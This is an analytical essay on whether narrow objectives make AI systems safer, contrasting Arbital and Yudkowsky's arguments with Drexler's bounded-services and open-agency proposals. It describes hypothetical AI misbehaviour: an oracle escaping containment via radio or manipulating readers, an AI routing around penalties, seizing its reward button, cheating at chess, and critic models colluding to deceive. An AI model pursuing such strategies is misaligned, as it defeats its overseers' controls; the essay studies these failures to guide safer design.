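# Does narrowing an AI system's objective narrow the solutions it can reach?

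## Objectives, action spaces and what each one limits

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by search. An engineer chooses a measure of success, such as games won or minutes saved, and a procedure tries many ways of acting and keeps those that score well. Engineers run such searches largely because they often find solutions the engineer never had in mind. This can also lead to accidents, because a solution can score well and still do damage that the measure doesn't capture. Keeping the task small, such as only planning deliveries or only translating text, seems to leave little room for surprises. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much protection this gives, partly because "narrow" can mean several different things.

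The *objective* is the measure that ranks a system's behaviour or outputs during training, search or use. The *scorer* is the program, test or person that turns a result into a score. The *action space* is every physical or digital action the system can take at each step. A *strategy* is a complete way of acting, including how later actions depend on earlier events; machine-learning researchers call it a policy. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for high-scoring strategies, such as simulated evolution, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a route planner.

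### Reachable, findable and selected strategies

The *reachable set* R contains every strategy that the action space and the environment permit, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A *findable* strategy is one in R that a given system can discover with its knowledge and computing budget. If F is the part of R that the system finds, and U(s) is the score the objective gives a strategy s, then the *selected* strategy is the s in F with the largest U(s).

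The definition of R does not include U. A van that can drive through a schoolyard can still do so after its owner sets the route planner to avoid schoolyards. So, for a given environment, it is true by definition that the action space determines what is reachable. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about which strategies a system will find and which of those it will select.

Limits on the action space can be very effective. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry in the online AI-safety encyclopedia Arbital, describes a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot foresee the program's moves but knows that it will not knock over the board, because the program has no arm to do so, whatever its objective.

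However, a small action space does not guarantee small effects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses, which is an action space of one bit. A similar caution applies to systems that output only text. In a 2018 talk titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described a translation system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. But people read those strings and act on them. Drexler accepts in his 2019 report of the same title that question-answering systems inevitably affect the world through what their clients do.

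A system may be unable to find many of the strategies it could carry out. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person might think of running river water over nearby surfaces, but not of an air conditioner. Even a sketch of one would not look like a solution, because the facts that explain why it works were unknown. Arbital uses the example to show how a better-informed system could surprise us, but ignorance limits a machine in the same way. Drexler points out that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs, except for what the system can infer. He adds that inference has limits, since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

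The objective therefore matters in two ways. It ranks the strategies that a finished system finds, and it shapes the system during development, which affects what the system can later find. This means the objective can shrink F without changing R. For example, if training rewards only translation and penalizes the use of computing power, the resulting system will probably be poor at planning vehicle routes, because training did not reward that skill.

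### Three meanings of a "narrow" objective

People call an objective narrow when it includes few variables, as in "Get the box to the other side of the room." Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave the standard warning: when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. The damage comes from a trade-off between the objective and the variables it omits, not from indifference alone. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box and finds a vase in its path. Going around the vase takes longer, and the objective includes no penalty for breaking it, so even a tiny gain in speed is reason enough to break it.

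It is less certain how often the trade-off arises. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that Russell's claim is not obviously true in general. The claim is likely to hold when maximizing a variable drives it to values that would not occur naturally, but it may not hold when the variable only has to take some plausible value. Formal work, including *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), examines what happens when designers leave out features that turn out to matter.

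An objective can also be narrow because it is bounded in time, space and scope. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited region, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task by this definition. Less obviously, neither is a goal the entry takes from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a magic broomstick must fill a cauldron by one o'clock. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then and 0 otherwise. The goal looks modest because it involves a single cauldron, a fixed deadline and a maximum score of 1.

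But suppose the broomstick maximizes its *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because a camera or a memory chip might be faulty. Each extra bucket raises it slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital's fix is to accept any strategy with an expected score of at least 0.95, which removes the incentive to keep adding water. But it does not rule out a catastrophe at five past one, or a flood, since a flooded workshop also contains a full cauldron.

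To rule those out, the objective has to include penalties, which is the remaining sense of "narrow". Suppose each bucket subtracts 0.01 points. A bucket that raises the probability of success from 0.990 to 0.995 is then a net loss, so the broomstick stops. Drexler similarly separates the effects of bounds and penalties. Under a bounded objective, remote and long-term effects add no value, so the system does not aim at them, though they may still happen. If the objective also penalizes resource use and unintended effects, stronger optimization tends to reduce both.

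Side effects are harder to penalize than water use because they are harder to measure. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalizing a system's impact or capping it with a budget, and they show how the obvious measures fail. If the penalty grows with how far the world has moved from its initial state, the system will resist every change, including changes that people make. Comparing the world with what would have happened had the system done nothing is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. A spinning fan may also count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designers represent it.

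Making an objective narrower in one of these senses can make it broader in another. An objective that mentions few variables is narrow because of what it omits, whereas bounds and penalties make an objective longer, and somebody has to think of them and write them down. "Be fast" is narrow only in the first sense. "Deliver this parcel to this address by noon, on at most two litres of fuel, and leave everything else as it was" has a much narrower purpose but specifies much more.

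### A delivery with sixteen possible plans

Suppose a courier firm's planning program must settle four yes/no questions about a trip: whether the van drives fast, takes the toll road, cuts through a schoolyard, and cuts through a hospital's ambulance bay. If the choices are independent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 plans, and the van can carry out all of them. The firm has thought about the schoolyard but not the ambulance bay, so the ambulance bay is an *unmodeled degree of freedom*, something the system can influence but its designers left out of their picture of the task.

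The firm might write the objective as "be fast, avoid the schoolyard". This settles two of the four questions and leaves two open, so 4 plans satisfy it, and 2 of them go through the ambulance bay. The firm could instead keep the objective at "be fast" and have the schoolyard gate locked. Only 8 plans are then reachable, and half of them are fast. These are the same 4 plans, so moving the restriction from the objective to the action space doesn't change which plans the firm will accept.

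If the firm fits the van with a control that keeps it on approved roads (the ordinary route and the toll road), 4 plans are reachable and 2 of them are fast. Neither of those 2 uses the ambulance bay, even though nobody has yet thought about the bay. The firm could instead put the same list of roads into the objective by having the scorer reject any trip that leaves them. All 16 plans would then stay reachable, and the objective would accept the same 2.

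| Restriction | Where it sits | Reachable plans | Accepted plans | Accepted plans that use the bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolyard forbidden | Objective | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Schoolyard gate locked | Action space | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Only approved roads count | Objective | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Only approved roads drivable | Action space | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Either kind of list, one that forbids what it names or one that permits only what it names, can therefore be part of the objective or the action space. In this example, whether the bay stays available depends on which kind of list is used, not on where it is placed. The difference between the two kinds grows quickly with the number of overlooked features. With ten overlooked yes/no features, a list of prohibitions leaves all 1,024 combinations open, and only one of them avoids every overlooked feature. Amodei and colleagues raise the practical side of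 this problem, doubting that designers can identify and penalize every possible disruption.

Permission lists also have drawbacks. The approved-roads rule excludes a harmless shortcut that the firm would have welcomed. The rule also depends on how well the firm knows the roads it approved, since one may run past a school when lessons end. Such lists work best in a *well-characterized domain*, where people know the rules and possible effects well enough to bound what any strategy can do. Noughts and crosses on paper is such a domain, because a person can check every line of play.

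How a restriction can fail still depends on where it is placed. A prohibition in the objective works only if the scorer detects violations and the system follows the score. A locked gate requires neither, but it must be strong enough to stop the van. If the van can break through, the plans that cross the schoolyard were reachable all along.

We can't tell from the number of accepted plans which one the system will select. If the objective ranks trips by travel time, an optimizer that knows about the ambulance bay will use it whenever the rules allow it and it saves a minute, but not when it is a detour. A penalty for fuel use would not help, because a shortcut saves fuel too. A penalty for side effects would help if it counted a delayed ambulance. If the program plans from a map that does not show the bay, it cannot find the plans that use it, even though it could carry them out.

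### The two positions

The first position, found in Arbital's entries, concerns *rich domains*. A domain is rich if its strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search, and its known rules do not let us exclude outcomes with certainty. On this view, nearly every real setting is rich, or might be for all we know. A strong optimizer may find strategies there that its designers could not have listed, even when its task is modest, because the available options depend on the world rather than the task. Predictability therefore requires restricting the options themselves. *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions an attempt to do this in research on oracles, systems that only answer questions, by restricting an oracle's options so drastically that its domain becomes strategically narrow. The entry calls achieving this, and knowing that it has been achieved, a central difficulty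 of the approach.

Drexler holds the other position, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". He expects advanced AI to consist largely of *bounded services*, systems that each deliver a limited result for a specific task in limited time with limited resources. Such a system may be able to reach strange, far-reaching solutions, but finding them takes search and knowledge that the task does not reward, and carrying them out uses resources that count against the score. Stronger optimization should then hold the system more tightly to its task. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay in which Drexler restates the view, still lists *specification gaming* (scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose) among the real remaining risks, and classes it as a problem for engineering and governance.

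## Chess in the real world: the argument that options cannot all be foreseen

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the first position with a game of chess. On an abstract board, a player who has to win can only make legal moves. White has 20 of them at the start, and every later position also offers a finite number. In a room with a human opponent, the objective is still to win, but there are many more ways to do it. The list in Arbital starts with a move that this particular opponent is likely to misread. It goes on to bribing the opponent with candy, drugging or shooting them, switching pieces while they look away, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the most far-fetched entry, the player uses badly designed circuits as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network, and builds a smarter program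 there. (Experiments with evolved circuits make the radio, at least, less absurd than it sounds.)

These options require very different abilities. Any chess program can play the misleading move, because it is legal. Bribery requires some way of communicating, and drugging someone requires hands or an accomplice. The radio requires only the computer the program already runs on.

Moving chess from its abstract form into a real tournament enlarges the action space and also makes the score easier to corrupt. The rules of abstract chess define checkmate, so only a sequence of legal moves can count as a win. In a tournament, a person records the result and may not know that the loser took a bribe.

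### Rich domains and unpredictable players

Richness is relative to our own intelligence, and abstract chess meets only one of the two conditions for it. It has too many strategies for us to search, but its rules let us exclude some outcomes with certainty. For example, no sequence of moves will add a thirty-third piece to the board.

Yudkowsky places his examples on a spectrum that runs from logical noughts and crosses through logical chess, logical Go, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain and the internet to the real world. Real-world noughts and crosses ranks above logical Go because the room where it is played contains a person and electrical equipment. The game is trivial, but its rules don't limit what can happen to either of them.

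Yudkowsky calls a system *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether a system is uncontainable depends on both the domain and the observer. For the novice described earlier, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world.

People usually fail to foresee a system's moves because it is more skilled than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. Arbital also describes a less familiar cause, which is that a system weaker than a person overall may still search parts of a domain that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this kind, so a system does not have to be superhuman to surprise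 its designers. The result can still be predictable when the moves are not. A novice playing a strong chess program cannot guess its next move but can be fairly sure of losing.

The claim that "almost all" real-world domains are rich is vague. Yudkowsky makes it more precise by proposing that we assign a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable whenever its options are more complicated than those of a certain very restricted oracle. He doesn't derive this number, and it is the probability that we cannot predict the system, not that the system does harm. The proposal makes more sense as a rule of caution than as an estimate. Designers who rely on a domain being narrow should state that assumption, because a more intelligent system might find a way around it.

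### The provability oracle

The restricted oracle comes from an imagined conversation between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts it would be safe. Alice first seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also produce radio waves. She puts layers of simulation between the program and its hardware, and he replies that the program could still manipulate the people who read its answers. She then limits each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives, so the timing carries no message. But Alice plans to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI, and a single bit is enough to steer that choice.

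In Alice's final design, the system outputs only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs use Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and reports 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that the design might work but says it is now useless. Alice answers that it could advance mathematics by centuries. Bob replies that researchers rarely know which theorem they need, and that a system that suggested theorems would again have a rich channel for influencing people.

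This design is safer than the other one-bit design because people fix the question and a separate program checks the proof. Nobody can check the answer to a policy question this way. Bob calls the design "useless", but his standard is demanding, since he wants a system that can protect the world from other AIs. Most people would find a machine that could settle open mathematical questions on request very useful, so someone with more modest aims may accept restricting a system's options this severely.

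### Forbidding strategies one at a time

Designers who cannot restrict the options so tightly might try to forbid bad strategies as they appear. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky explains why he expects this to fail. His example is an AI whose objective is to make people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages its programmers to give it more computing power, and it begins to consider giving people heroin, which scores very well. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin.

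As the AI becomes slightly more capable, its best plan changes to giving people cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the official schedule, and the AI plans research into a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. After further penalties, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign. Once the programmers penalize persuasion as well, the AI goes back to helping landladies. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

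In symbols, the objective U₁ leads to a bad plan X₁, so the programmers subtract a penalty P₁ that covers X₁. The new objective U₂ = U₁ − P₁ works well until the AI can think of more plans. It then selects X₂, which closely resembles X₁ but falls just outside the penalty. The AI can now find more strategies than before, although the set it can reach may not have changed.

Suppose heroin scores 50 points, an unlisted drug scores 49 and ordinary help scores 5. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its score to −50, which makes the unlisted drug the best plan. Raising the penalty to a million would not change this, because the penalty does not apply to the unlisted drug. The penalty would work only if the AI could not find the unlisted drug, or if every bad plan outside the penalty scored less than ordinary help.

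Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for the problem. The first is that the system searches by a criterion that similar strategies also satisfy, as when two drugs have the same effect on happiness. The second is that the domain is rich, so designers can't be sure they have described all the relevant alternatives. In logical noughts and crosses, by contrast, designers who forbid the centre square can check that no other square plays the same strategic role. The third is that the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. Chess does not meet this precondition, because people can define checkmate exactly. They therefore do not have to keep patching a chess program's definition of good play, even though they cannot recognize every winning move.

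Businesses sometimes behave this way when a government outlaws a profitable practice, switching to a close substitute that is barely legal. An early example from AI is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so damaged ships at the front could change places with fresh ones. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow this exchange. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. This is Lenat's description of his own program, but it suggests that the problem can arise even in a game with written rules, if the rules are complicated enough.

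Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should work within conservative categories of permitted strategies. The delivery example gave one reason to prefer listing what is permitted, and the nearest unblocked strategy problem adds another. As a system improves, it keeps finding new plans, which a list of prohibitions would allow by default. A list of permitted strategies excludes them until someone approves them.

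### Danger in the plan rather than the planner

Another way to reduce the risk might be to build software that recommends actions but does not take them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012, using Google Maps as his example. The program scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a *tool*. It calculates which action would maximize some quantity and summarizes the result for a person, whereas an *agent* carries out the action it calculates.

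*Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), interprets his argument about tool AI as the claim that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. Karnofsky's tool already searches for whatever maximizes a quantity, so it could produce the same strange plan as an agent. The driver's decision then protects against the plan only if the driver can see what is wrong with it.

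The notes suggest that the risk depends partly on what the software searches for. One program might look for a plan that its user could follow to make many paperclips. Making the plan attractive would not raise its score, because a plan so unpleasant that nobody would adopt it scores just as well. Another program might look for the message that would cause the most paperclips, and in that search persuasiveness does raise the score. The user of the first program could still overlook a flaw, but the search would not have favoured plans that hide their flaws. Some useful software may not select outputs for their effects at all. For instance, a program that describes the consequences of a user's plan selects its output for accuracy.

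A commenter on the notes imagined how a route planner's recommendations could come to depend on their effects. Suppose the service learns from drivers' movements which recommendations reduce congestion for everyone. If drivers who never arrive do not count against a route, the service may learn to favour routes with more accidents, even though it still only displays routes on a screen.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, drew a similar distinction in an online discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He suggested that solving intellectual problems seems less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output affects the world, whatever the programmers call the task. This is true but does little to settle whether some tasks are less dangerous, since a program that plays Pac-Man also affects the world and its best strategies are harmless.

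Yudkowsky also argued that a simple goal can require complicated behaviour when the world is complicated. A rulebook that covered every situation would be unmanageably long, so an effective system has to observe the world and work out its own actions. He expects the skills involved to carry over from one task to another, just as a system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones.

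Rob Bensinger went further in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) by leaving the planner out of the argument. He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all possible written plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the working of a human brain at high speed). He thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

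Bensinger reasons that such a difficult project usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do a great deal of damage. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it involves gathering resources and eliminating threats. People could threaten the plan, and they depend on resources that it could use. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans would be safe, but thinks the vast majority would not be.

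### Four premises

The argument that a narrow objective gives little protection has roughly this form:

1. In almost any real setting, a modest objective permits harmful strategies that its designers have not thought of.
2. The designers cannot remove these strategies by forbidding the ones they notice.
3. A strong optimizer will find some of those that remain.
4. At least one of these will score higher than every harmless strategy the optimizer finds.

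If all four premises are true, the optimizer will select a harmful strategy. Yudkowsky's chess list is good evidence for the first premise, provided the system has the physical or digital means to carry out the items on it. But the premise does not follow merely from everything in the world being connected. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, whose gravity pulls very slightly on the Moon. We don't expect an AI to use this connection, because it could not isolate any effect it could control.

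The second premise is less secure. A commenter on the Arbital entry, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, agreed that adding penalties to an explicit objective looks hopeless but doubted that sensible designers would try it. He expected them to look for systems that do not maximize an explicitly defined quantity. Yudkowsky replied that he expected such designs to end up maximizing something over a rich domain once people worked out the details.

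Stuart Armstrong, another AI-safety researcher, replied that a system might learn from its patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that hurries and breaks a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after another patch it breaks a red one. The robot could instead infer from these patches that it should not break any vases. Even the first patch requires inference, because it must apply in every location and lighting. Armstrong hoped that a sufficiently varied set of patches would let a system infer very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children. He left open whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

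How well this approach works depends partly on which rules are simplest to learn. A rule against breaking vases is simpler than one against breaking white vases, so a learner that prefers simple rules will tend to generalize correctly. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button. A system that learned this would have a reason to take control of the button.

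The third premise requires the system to find the strategy, which it may not do even if one exists. Ngo suggested in the dialogue that a system trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of its purpose after a week, since nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky was not reassured. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000.

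Ngo later pointed out in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI systems had solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, claims that training will leave flaws in a system that do not matter for its task, just as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did not affect his chess. The essay also considers the objection that developers may train a single system in strategic planning, influencing people and controlling machines. Such a system would be much better equipped to find the strategies on Yudkowsky's list than one trained only on chess positions.

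Bensinger's thought experiment does not close this gap, because engineers do not draw plans at random. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training favours simple solutions among those that perform well, and Bensinger acknowledges in a footnote that a random plan is not a particularly good approximation of a machine-learning system. He argues that we trust ordinary plans because they are weak or because humans made them, and that neither reason will apply to advanced AI. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show how often training would lead to a dangerous plan. Even if 99 of every 100 successful plans were dangerous, a search that favoured the remaining one could still be safe.

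The fourth premise depends on how well the ordinary strategy works. Suppose a chess program wins 999 games in 1,000 by playing normally. Drugging the opponent could raise its chance of winning by at most 0.001. If the arbiter has a 1% chance of noticing and awarding the game to the opponent, drugging reduces the program's chance of winning from 0.999 to at most 0.99. The program would therefore play normally even if its objective gave no weight to the opponent's health. Now suppose the opponent is much stronger and the program wins only one game in ten. If drugging always works when the arbiter misses it, then even if the arbiter catches half of all attempts, drugging raises the program's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.5.

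This suggests that harmful strategies become more attractive as a task becomes harder to do by ordinary means. Bensinger limits his claim to states of the world that are sufficiently hard to reach. Shah (2022), summarizing the dialogue in his *Alignment Newsletter*, describes Yudkowsky's concern as being about "high-impact, world-rewriting plans". For an easy task such as making tea, many short plans succeed without gathering unusual resources, so Bensinger's argument gives little reason to worry about them.

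But the kind of difficulty also matters. A theorem can be extremely difficult to prove and still require no knowledge of people. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that engineers could build a superhuman theorem prover without giving it general skill at pursuing goals in the world. He considered scientific research more dangerous because it requires hypotheses about the real world and often experiments to test them.

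An easy task can also lead to extreme behaviour if extra effort has no downside, as with the broomstick that keeps pouring water into a full cauldron. In the chess example, drugging is unattractive to the stronger player because they could lose the game if the arbiter notices. Drexler argues that designers can build similar downsides into ordinary AI services.

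## An engineering-design service: Drexler's case for bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler considers an AI service that designs machines. The service discusses with a customer what to build, explores candidate designs, estimates how well each would perform and explains its proposals. This is a demanding test of his view because the service has to model the outside world, make plans and talk to people. Bostrom feared that a question-answering system with these abilities could recruit people as unwitting tools.

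Drexler proposes dividing the work among components, each with a limited task. None has the task of improving its own structure or maximizing a score that depends on the state of the whole world. He points out that human engineers already divide design work in much the same way. A single all-purpose system would have to do the same jobs, but nobody outside it could see them.

### A request for a garage reactor

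In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a fusion generator that is cheap, simple enough to build in a garage and able to power a house. This request tests every stage of Drexler's service. It would go first to a conversational component, which turns words, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal description of what the customer wants.

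An unforeseen solution at this stage could change what the customer wants instead of improving the reactor. If the component's score depends on customer satisfaction, it may learn to talk people into wanting whatever is easiest to design. Drexler would score advice by the results it would have if the customer followed it, so that persuading the customer does not raise the score. He is less sure that competing firms will do this. Even systems that give people what they think they want can do harm, and he compares them to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy.

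The next component turns the informal description into a technical specification, such as an output of ten kilowatts and a maximum level of radiation at the garage wall. If the customer forgets to mention a requirement, the search may pick a design that violates it because that design scores best. Drexler would fill the gaps with a model that predicts human approval. Developers could train it on news, history, fiction and law, and on the answers of volunteers who try to fool it with difficult cases. The model would add standard features by default and drop options with predictable and seriously harmful side effects, such as irradiating the neighbours, without the customer having to ask.

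A model of human approval is more promising than adding one penalty at a time, because it can cover cases that nobody has listed. But it predicts how people would react to an outcome, not the outcome itself. Drexler expects approval models to judge a plan's intended consequences well, but he accepts that they may miss consequences that nobody can predict.

The core of the service then proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A design can exploit any error in the simulation. For example, if the simulator treats every weld as perfect, a reactor that depends on perfect welds will score well and then leak. Penalizing the use of computing power doesn't help, because a flawed design may take no more computation to find than a sound one. Drexler relies on later stages to catch such errors. Once a design is in use, the service tracks unexpected failures and uses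 what it learns to improve future designs. This works well when early failures are small and easy to notice.

Designs that score well go on to screening, where other AI systems check them for flaws and compare them with rival designs. Screening fails if these critics cooperate with the system that proposed the design. Drexler thinks such collusion would be fragile if the systems differ in their abilities, knowledge and roles, and if some of them act as competitors or adversarial judges. A capable system would predict that deception was risky, because the others might not join in. But even without colluding, critics that learned from the same engineering literature may all overlook the same danger.

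Finally, a person chooses among the options. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options, and that people usually have time to consider them when the stakes are high. He recommends comparing options by *Pareto* criteria, rejecting one only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose reactor A costs £10,000 and weighs two tonnes, B costs £15,000 and weighs one tonne, and C costs £16,000 and weighs two tonnes. The service can reject C, because A is cheaper and no heavier. It can offer both A and B and let the customer decide whether saving a tonne is worth £5,000.

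However, this comparison covers only the properties that somebody thought to include. If the service does not assess how easily each reactor could be turned into a weapon, the customer may choose the more dangerous one because it is lighter.

### How optimization could remove dangerous abilities

Most of these safeguards inspect plans that a component has already produced. Drexler also claims that optimization can stop many dangerous plans from forming. He compares AI systems to vehicles, which get worse at other jobs when they are optimized for one. A competitive race car, for example, cannot carry a load of passengers. In an AI system, knowledge and skills that the task does not need take up memory, training time and computing power. An optimizer that penalizes the use of these resources will tend to remove the unneeded knowledge and skills.

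A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose an optimizer deducts 1 point per request from a design system's score for the computing power that some piece of knowledge uses. The knowledge helps with one request in 1,000, and then it improves the design by 100 points. Its average benefit is 0.1 points per request, so the optimizer will drop it. If computing becomes twenty times cheaper, the deduction falls to 0.05 points and the optimizer will keep the knowledge.

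Drexler anticipates part of this problem. He says that the charge for computing need not match its market price, and that developers can set it higher to shape the system. In the example, they could keep charging 1 point after the real cost had fallen to 0.05. But they would then give up a small improvement in their designs, which a competitor might not be willing to do.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to planning. What he calls a *perverse plan* achieves its goal through an unexpected mechanism with surprising side effects. To form one, a system may need to model parts of the world that have little to do with its task, and this modelling either takes too many resources or requires information that developers left out to save resources. Drexler concludes that optimization can avoid risks that nobody has considered. This is his most direct answer to Yudkowsky's argument that designers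 can't list every bad strategy, since they may not need to list those strategies if the system is unable to form them.

Drexler also suggests a way to make a component's abilities easier to see. If a component can call on an efficient outside service, such as a physics simulator, optimization will discourage it from developing the same ability internally. Developers can then monitor its calls even if they don't understand its internal workings. For example, a system that organizes food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a service that synthesizes neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

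The argument can be written as a comparison between an ordinary plan and a strange one. Let *g* be the extra value the strange plan adds to the task, *k* the penalty for the extra resources it uses, including those spent finding it, and *d* the penalty for its additional side effects. The strange plan scores higher only if *g* > *k* + *d*. Bounding the task limits *g*, and penalizing resource use and side effects raises *k* and *d*. Stronger optimization makes the system follow this comparison more closely, which is safe only if *g*, *k* and *d* reflect what people care about.

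Drexler's claim that stronger optimization reduces risk therefore depends on both a bounded objective and penalties for resource use and unintended effects. To limit which solutions the system can find, the penalty for computing must also be substantial.

Drexler's chapters on optimization and design do not require that a task belong to a well-characterized domain, where strange and harmful options are rare and people can check for them. That condition is a natural addition, but it is a reconstruction of his view. He comes close to stating it when he writes that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also leaves open how many tasks are as easy to contain as translation.

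The reconstruction strengthens the argument, because the side-effect penalty *d* is only as good as the developers' knowledge of the possible effects. But it also makes the argument apply to fewer tasks. If Yudkowsky is right that almost every real setting is rich, few services would fully meet the added condition, and the others would depend on screening and human choice.

### Translators that can also plan routes

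Drexler illustrates his claim by predicting that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path" and that an efficient path planner will never translate. General-purpose language models now translate well and will also plan a delivery route if a user asks.

Drexler's prediction can be partly defended because it refers to "efficient" translators. A general model has a lot of knowledge that a translator doesn't need, so it may not count as efficient in his sense. On this reading, the prediction still holds for fully optimized translators, but it is a less useful guide to the systems people use. Firms also consider the cost of developing and maintaining a separate system for every task, and one general model can be cheaper overall.

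In a later chapter of his report, Drexler accepts that good translation requires knowledge of human motives, sport, cultural references and technical subjects. He therefore distinguishes two ways of limiting a system's abilities: restricting its knowledge and training it for a particular task. A translation system may know a lot about chemistry and still only translate text.

The two chapters are compatible, but the second weakens the first one's argument. Cost-sensitive optimization removes only the knowledge that a task doesn't need, and a demanding task may need almost everything. A good translator of reactor manuals, for example, should understand reactors. For a task like this, safety depends more on what training has taught the system to do with its knowledge than on what it knows.

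Drexler also describes an experiment that shows a model can gain abilities with few additional parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google researchers trained one system to translate between twelve pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters, no more than a model for a single pair, and its performance was reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. When many tasks use the same knowledge, the model doesn't have to store it separately for each one. In the earlier calculation, knowledge that helped with one request in 1,000 was not worth keeping. If it helps with one in five of the varied requests that a general model receives, its average benefit is 20 points, compared with a penalty of 1 point for keeping it.

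*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report, says that Drexler neglected *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had the impression from the report that firms would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on the critique went further and argued that the field was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

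Drexler reassessed the report in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems, but language models had shown that one technology could provide translation, programming, medical advice and many other services. He still thought the services model described AI development well, because developers use further training and prompts to fit a general model to a particular role.

Drexler also conceded that a model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily play the role of a dangerous agent, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. He still saw pressure to make language models smaller and more efficient. But more capable models also attract more demand, so people run more copies, which can increase total resource use and unintended effects. Penalizing a system for the resources it uses on one task therefore does not limit the combined effects of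 a million such tasks.

### Limits on roles instead of abilities

In an essay on what he calls the *open agency model*, Drexler describes a system in which some models propose plans, others criticize and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a fixed schedule and budget. People set the goals and revise the plans as the work proceeds. He no longer relies on components that lack dangerous abilities, and he stresses that models of any ability could fill any of the roles.

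This changes how the protection works. In the 2019 chapter on optimization, a component is safe partly because it cannot find a strange strategy. In the open agency model, a proposer may find many but has no power to carry them out. The critics can reject them, and Drexler says a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The AI model that carries out a plan has only the time, money and access that its role allows.

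The newer argument fits today's general models better, but it brings Drexler closer to Yudkowsky's position. If a system has broad knowledge, its safety depends more on restricting its options and checking its plans. A penalty for overspending only lowers the score, whereas a bank that refuses the payment prevents it, like the locked schoolyard gate in the delivery example.

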